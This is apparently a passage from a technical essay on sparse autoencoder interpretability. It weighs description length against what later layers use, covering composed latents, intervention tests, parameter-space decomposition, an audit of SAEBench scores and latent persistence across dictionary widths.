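The post also discusses coloured shapes, with two colours and two shapes. Even if later layers read colour and shape independently, an autoencoder with four latents will learn the four combinations, since one active latent is sparser than two. The post states that the combinations also have the shorter description length, but this depends on the code. If active latents have fixed strengths and each latent is coded separately, the four combinations take 3.25 bits and the four individual colours and shapes take 4. If the decoder's offset also represents a default image, the combinations take 2.43 bits and the individual colours and shapes take 2.

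The calculation uses only the frequencies of the images, so its result would be the same whether the later layers read colour alone, shape alone or specific combinations. Description length therefore can't show which of these the later layers read, unless the count includes something about those layers.

This also works against the compositional code. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the post's authors describe two groups of nine features, with three active in each group. Six parts are then active, but nine combinations are, so an autoencoder should learn the parts. They point out that the network might use the combinations anyway, if those suit its later computations better. (The count of nine assumes that every combination present must fire. Because directions add, three combinations that use each part once would give the same sum.)

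A composed latent is therefore not always a mistake. If a later neuron responds to red triangles but not to other red shapes or other triangles, "red triangle" is the right unit for describing what that neuron detects.

One commenter considers the question moot, because the network doesn't use human concepts and any readable translation will do. The effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers, taken together, would reveal the effect of "red". The authors had already told the same commenter that working out the network's features from its later computations is the whole purpose of a decomposition. Both points can be right, because a person who only wants to know that the network represents redness can use either dictionary, but one who wants to know how the network computes has to find out what the later layers use.

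### Changing the colour while keeping the shape

An intervention can settle the matter for a particular neuron in a later layer. Let $y(c, s)$ be the neuron's response when the activation contains colour $c$ and shape $s$. Start with a red triangle, subtract $v_{\text{red}}$ from the activation, add $v_{\text{blue}}$ and leave everything else unchanged. Repeat this with a red circle, and compare the two effects:

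$$I = \big[y(\text{red}, \text{triangle}) - y(\text{blue}, \text{triangle})\big] - \big[y(\text{red}, \text{circle}) - y(\text{blue}, \text{circle})\big]$$

If the neuron responds to colour and shape separately, changing the colour has the same effect on both shapes, so $I = 0$. If its response is 1 for red triangles and 0 for everything else, $I = 1$.

Intermediate values of $I$ are possible. Suppose the neuron adds the strengths of red and triangle, subtracts a threshold $b$ and replaces negative results with zero. With $b = 1$ it detects only the conjunction, and with $b = 0$ it responds to each part separately. With $b = 0.2$, its responses are 1.8 to a red triangle, 0.8 to a blue triangle or a red circle, and 0 to a blue circle, so $I = 0.2$. The network may also have some neurons of each kind, so that neither dictionary suits all of them.

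The experiment doesn't require choosing between the dictionaries, because the same change can be written in both. Replacing "red triangle" with "blue triangle" subtracts $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{triangle}}$ and adds $v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{triangle}}$. The triangle terms cancel, leaving $v_{\text{blue}} - v_{\text{red}}$, which is also the change from replacing "red" with "blue".

Overlapping directions make it harder to keep the shape fixed, because subtracting $v_{\text{red}}$ may also change the "triangle" signal a neuron receives. A commenter on the post recommends changing the activation along a direction perpendicular to all the other features' directions. This is only approximately possible when there are more features than dimensions.

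Chanin and colleagues ran part of such a test on the word "short" by removing only the "starts with S" component of a latent's direction. The result showed that the network was using that component, which could not have been determined from L0 or a bit count.

### Counting the connections to later layers

Instead of testing one neuron at a time, one can include the later layers in the description. Suppose that the next layer has five neurons that each read one colour and three that each read one shape. Each part in a compositional code needs one connection, or eight in total. Each of the 15 composed latents has to connect to a colour reader and a shape reader, which makes 30. If the next layer reads combinations instead, the order is reversed:

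| The next layer reads | Connections from 8 parts | Connections from 15 composed latents |
|---|---|---|
| five colours and three shapes | 8 | 30 |
| all 15 combinations | 30 | 15 |
| both | 38 | 45 |

The gap widens quickly with more factors. If there are six factors of ten values each, and every value has its own reader, the parts need 60 connections, while the million combinations need six million.

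*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for feature splitting. Larger dictionaries have more latents and therefore more connections, even if the layer between them does something very simple. Much of the description is then redundant. In the table, for example, the three latents for red shapes each need their own connection to the same "red" reader.

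However, adding these connections to the earlier message would hardly change which code is shorter. If each connection takes 7 bits for its weight, plus the bits that name its two ends, the connections take 104 bits for the parts and about 417 for the composed latents. The sender transmits these bits only once, and by the upper bound the composed latents save 9.1 bits on every image, so they make up the difference after 35 images. Counting connections favours the parts only if the researcher wants to explain the connections themselves, because then their bits aren't spread over more and more activations.

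Braun and colleagues look for the shortest description, averaged over the data, of the mechanisms the network uses. They describe the network's weights by splitting them into components that must add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and reproducing the network's output on each input should require as few components as possible.

The coloured shapes show why this discourages composed units. Eight components, one for each reader, add up to the original weights, and a red triangle needs two of them. If there were instead 15 composed components, three would involve red and five would involve triangles. To add up to the original weights, those three would have to split the "red" reader's weights between them, and those five the "triangle" reader's. With equal shares, the "red triangle" component alone would give a third of the correct response to red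 and a fifth of the correct response to triangle. Reproducing the full response would take all seven components that involve red, triangles or both.

An autoencoder has no comparable limit. It can add any number of latents that repeat the direction of "red", because its latents don't have to add up to a fixed total. Braun and colleagues demonstrated their method only on toy models, where it recovered the known mechanisms with a small error. The method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to use on real networks.

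### Choosing a dictionary first and labelling it afterwards

Researchers usually train a dictionary first and then ask a person or a language model to label its latents. Ayonrinde objects that these two steps don't define a single explanation of an activation. Suppose that a dictionary contains the directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3 = d_2 - \alpha d_1$, ignoring the rescaling to length 1. Then

$$d_1 + d_2 = (1+\alpha)\,d_1 + d_3$$

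Both sides use two latents and give the same vector, so they have equal L0 and equal error. But one explanation uses the label of $d_2$ and the other uses the label of $d_3$. The trained encoder will output one of these codes, but another encoder could output the other with the same dictionary, and the encoder isn't part of the message.

In the published example from Gemma 2, $\alpha$ is about 0.01, so $d_2$ and $d_3$ are almost the same direction. According to the automatic labels, one explanation concerns only symbols, while the other mentions expressing inability. The example therefore mainly shows that two latents with nearly equal directions can have very different labels, perhaps because they fire on different inputs.

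Description length can often break the tie. Let $\alpha = 3$, and suppose that when the first latent fires, half of the time its amplitude is near 1, and one time in 64 it is near 4. The amplitude then takes 1 bit in the first explanation and 6 bits in the second. If the other two latents take the same number of bits, the first explanation is 5 bits shorter.

But this choice again depends on how often amplitudes occur in the data, not on what later layers use. Some ties also remain. When all four latents are equally common, "red triangle" plus "blue circle" takes the same number of bits as "blue triangle" plus "red circle", even though the two pairs describe different images.

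### An audit of interpretability scores

A short code may not be readable, so researchers also try to measure readability directly. SAEBench, a public collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes AutoInterp, which uses a language model as a judge. Mencattini and colleagues audited nine SAEBench scores using their theorem that requiring purer latents cannot lower the best achievable L0 or error.

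They compared pairs of autoencoders trained on Gemma activations, where the first had no higher L0 and no higher error than the second, and was strictly lower on at least one. They expect the first to have more mixed latents, since it meets a tighter budget. The violation rate is the share of pairs that a score puts in the opposite order. A faithful score should have a rate of 0, and random ordering would give 0.5. Four of the nine results were:

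| Score | Violation rate, TopK | Violation rate, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used score clearly tracks how mixed the latents are, and that AutoInterp, which takes by far the most resources to run, is the worst at this.

However, the theorem doesn't justify this test. It concerns the purest dictionary possible within a given budget, whereas the audit compares individual trained dictionaries. Suppose the first dictionary has an L0 of 40, an error of 1.0 and a true mixing score of 0.1, while the second has an L0 of 50, an error of 1.2 and a true mixing score of 0.3. This is consistent with the theorem. The best dictionary within the looser budget has a mixing score of at most 0.1, because the first dictionary also fits that budget.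 The second is just worse on all three measures. The audit would still count the pair as a violation, even if the score measured mixing perfectly.

The audit depends on pairs in which at least one dictionary falls short of the best trade-off between L0 and error. If every autoencoder had the lowest possible error for its L0, a lower L0 would normally come with a higher error, and there would be almost nothing to compare. Mencattini and colleagues describe their results as evidence of misalignment, not a definitive measurement. They call their criterion necessary but not sufficient, though it isn't necessary for individual dictionaries.

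In 89% of the TopK pairs, the dictionary with the lower L0 and error also had the better AutoInterp score. If both dictionaries have the same width, the one with lower L0 and error also has the shorter description under the rules used earlier. So the AutoInterp result could equally be read as weak evidence that shorter descriptions are easier to interpret.

### Latents that persist in wider dictionaries

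If a network has definite reusable parts, dictionaries of different widths should keep finding them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn this idea into predictions that don't require counting bits. (They use "description length" for the largest number of latents active on any input.)

They assume that $M$ features describe every activation exactly, with at most $K$ present at once, and that every set of $K$ features occurs together at freely varying strengths. Under a further condition that keeps the directions sufficiently distinct, they prove that no exact dictionary can use fewer than $K$ latents per input, and that any exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents needs at least $2K$ on some inputs.

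The paper illustrates the pressure to represent parts separately with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to remove the sidewalk. Using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" is then simpler.

The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes with fixed strengths, where 15 composed latents describe every image exactly, with only one active per image. That dataset isn't rich, because the strengths never vary and no image has two colours. A hierarchy isn't rich either, since crimson never occurs without red. Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for hierarchies, which predicts that sufficiently wide dictionaries recover both the general and the specific features.

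To test the theory, they trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five wider dictionaries. Between dictionaries trained on different data, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding directions of high variance.

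They also examined hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. Each level was easiest to recover at one of the two largest widths, about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. Some general features became harder to recover as the dictionary grew, then became easier to recover again at a larger width. This improvement at large widths is surprising because Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries. Peng and colleagues stress that the number of active latents has to be right, so part of the difference may come from how sparse the dictionaries were.

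These results suggest that splitting need not continue indefinitely. They also fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that only 30% of latents matched between two very wide dictionaries, because the persistent features should be the common ones, and most features in a wide dictionary are rarer. But persistence doesn't prove that the network uses a feature. Every dictionary might find the curve that the network ignores, since the curve is in the data. Training on different data makes this less likely, but two features that often occur together in both datasets could still produce the same composed latent in both dictionaries.

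### When two latents are the same feature

Whether a latent persists also depends on what counts as a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish similarity in direction, in firing and in effect on the network's output. They prove that two latents can add the same direction and never fire together, or fire identically and add perpendicular directions.

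Absorption causes a milder disagreement. In the toy model, a clean general latent fires on 25% of inputs and an absorbed one on 20%, and both add the same direction. Their similarity of direction is 1, but their similarity of firing is

$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.20}} \approx 0.89$$

Comparing directions alone would miss the hole. Suvorikova and colleagues also match whole dictionaries, allowing one latent to correspond to several others in different proportions. In their simplified model of absorption, the share of the general latent that moves to the specific one equals the absorbed share. That share would be 20% here, and it measures the hole without a bit count.

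The similarity of effect between two latents with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ also depends on the later layers. If those layers respond linearly, removing a latent with direction $d$ changes the output in the direction $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output depends on the activation. The similarity of effect is then the latents' similarity of firing multiplied by the cosine between $Jd_1$ and $Jd_2$. Even if $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular, $J$ can map them to the same output direction.

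For an output that depends only on colour, $J v_{\text{triangle}} = 0$, so "red triangle" and "red" change it in the same direction. With three equally common shapes, "red triangle" fires on a third of the inputs where "red" fires, so their similarity of firing and their similarity of effect are both $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$.

The latents "red triangle" and "red circle" never fire together, so their similarity of effect is zero, although both change the colour output in exactly the same way. The cosine between $Jd_1$ and $Jd_2$ shows this match because it does not depend on how often the latents fire. If the cosine is 1 for every pair of latents that share a colour, they affect the output as copies of one reusable part, however many bits the dictionary takes. A neuron that detects only red triangles does not respond linearly to the two parts, so identifying it requires the full experiment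 with both colours and both shapes.
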